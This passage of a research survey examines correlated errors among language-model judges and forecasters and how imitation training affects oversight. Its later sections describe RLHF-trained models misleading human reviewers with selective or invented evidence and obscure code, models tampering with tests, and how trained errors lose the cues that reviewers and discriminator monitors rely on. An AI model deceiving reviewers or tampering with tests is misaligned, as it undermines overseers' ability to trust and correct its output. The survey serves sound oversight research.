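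If half the cases behave each way, the majority is wrong 6.4 percent of the time, and the correlation between any two checkers' errors is 0.5. The error rate rises even more for unanimous verdicts, from about one in 700 with independent checkers to about one in 17 in the mixed case.

Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results, one with 349 models and one with 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first and 60 percent on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would match 13 and 33 percent of the time. That baseline makes the evidence for correlated errors look stronger than it is, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models.

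Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. When they graded models against another model's answers, models weaker than the grader scored too high because shared mistakes counted as correct.

They also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants may have been poor matches, but if most models ranked someone too low, other employers were unlikely to rank that person higher.

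Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two models that are each right 90 percent of the time must often agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In one study, nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. With the judged model's accuracy held constant, the correlation between score and similarity was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 against 41 percent).

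Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, those with higher accuracy also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with an effect of post-training. However, they stress that these results are correlations. To establish a cause, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

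### How many independent votes a panel contains

Newer studies express the overlap as an effective number of voters. If n checkers have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes hold about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The three checkers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that pick the better of two answers. Their main panel combined five open models with two prompt styles each, and these ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was much more accurate but also more correlated:

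| Panel (400 comparisons) | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

A majority vote of three independent judges, each 92 percent accurate, would have been right about 98 percent of the time. Adding weaker models gave the panel more independent votes, but the panel still did slightly worse than the three strong models alone, so independence helps only if the judges are also accurate enough.

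Errors in the answer key could account for part of the correlation. If 3 percent of the reference answers were wrong, independent judges that were actually right 95 percent of the time would score about 92 percent, and their measured errors would have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels on their panel of open models and found it small, but the effect is larger for accurate judges because wrong labels account for more of their apparent mistakes.

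*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an even smaller effective number. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and together they were worth 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72 percent of 1,000 items, about the same as the best single model, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, and when they all gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time.

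In that test, an answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators, who were often divided, so some of the shared errors may be defensible minority readings. But Kohli gives an effective number of 5.8 for human annotators on the same dataset, so the models were less independent than people.

Models' forecasting errors also overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two forecasters who both say 50 percent will be off by the same amount whatever happens. The human figures also come from earlier research, which may have used easier or harder questions.

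### Imitating the same experts

No one has tested whether adversarial imitation would increase these correlations. In theory, the errors of two policies that perfectly match the same experts are as correlated as those of two experts picked at random. In the earlier case with two possible answers per question, that correlation is 0.47, because the experts' mistakes cluster on the same questions. If both policies always give the majority answer, the correlation rises to 1. Different discriminators or random starting points might instead lead two policies to lose different answers, and their errors could then overlap less.

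The closest experiment gives little reason to expect a large effect from shared training alone. Hossain and colleagues trained three open models by reinforcement learning on the same preference data and measured how correlated the models' errors as judges were before and after. The average correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But the training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 comparisons, and the direction of the change depended on which models they included. The training also rewarded correct judgments and involved no imitation.

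A direct test would be to train several different base models on one group's demonstrations, and to train copies of the same base models, each on demonstrations from a different, equally skilled group. If shared experts cause shared errors, errors should be more correlated in the first set of models. Repeating both setups with supervised fine-tuning would show how much the discriminator adds to the correlation.

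### Mistakes that look expert

Clumsy wording, an odd format or a misused term can prompt readers to check an answer more carefully. Suppose 10 percent of answers are wrong, and such awkwardness appears in 60 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. A reader who checks only the awkward answers catches 60 percent of the errors by checking 10.5 percent of the answers. If training reduces the awkwardness in wrong answers to 5 percent as well, checking only the awkward answers catches just 5 percent of the errors.

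Training against a discriminator could make errors harder to catch, because the model can learn the experts' style without their accuracy. This happened in the bug-fixing experiment by Damani and colleagues, but they didn't test whether reviewers then accepted more faulty fixes.

There is direct evidence that a related method, RLHF, can mislead reviewers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to predict human approval, then paid people to check the models' answers, with bonuses for correct judgments. Reviewers had three minutes to check an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or ten minutes to check a program.

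The training made answers more convincing but barely more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers accepted 41 percent of the original answers and 65 percent of the new ones. For programs, the rate at which reviewers accepted wrong answers rose by 18 percentage points. In one question-answering test, reviewers' overall error rate reached 58.5 percent, worse than guessing between the two choices.

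Reviewers' comments and the models' output suggest how this happened. The trained models gave selective or invented evidence for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. An automated detector was nearly perfect at finding deliberately planted flaws but did no better than chance on these answers.

The experiment used small models, hurried reviewers and weak rewards, such as a reward for programs that required passing only the two simplest tests. More careful reviewers or better rewards might reduce the effect. Wen and colleagues rewarded approval, whereas a discriminator rewards resemblance to experts. If the experts cite evidence accurately and the discriminator can check the citations, invented evidence would lower the reward. If it can't check them, the policy can earn the reward by copying the look of a well-supported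 answer.

Resemblance to experts can also make errors easier to find. A small edit gives a reviewer less to read than a complete rewrite. A discriminator can flag unusual behaviour, as it appears to have done when Damani and colleagues' combined method nearly eliminated test tampering. The discriminator received the submitted files, including the test file, where any tampering would be visible, but not the model's reasoning. Damani and colleagues caution that the method won't always prevent such cheating and that it depends on demonstrations of the desired behaviour.

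The discriminator is less useful as a monitor after training. If training succeeds, it can no longer distinguish the policy's answers from the experts', so its score can't be used to identify wrong answers. Any remaining errors are ones it didn't penalize enough. Developers who want an automated check on the finished model therefore need a detector they kept out of training, preferably one that tests facts or runs code instead of judging style.
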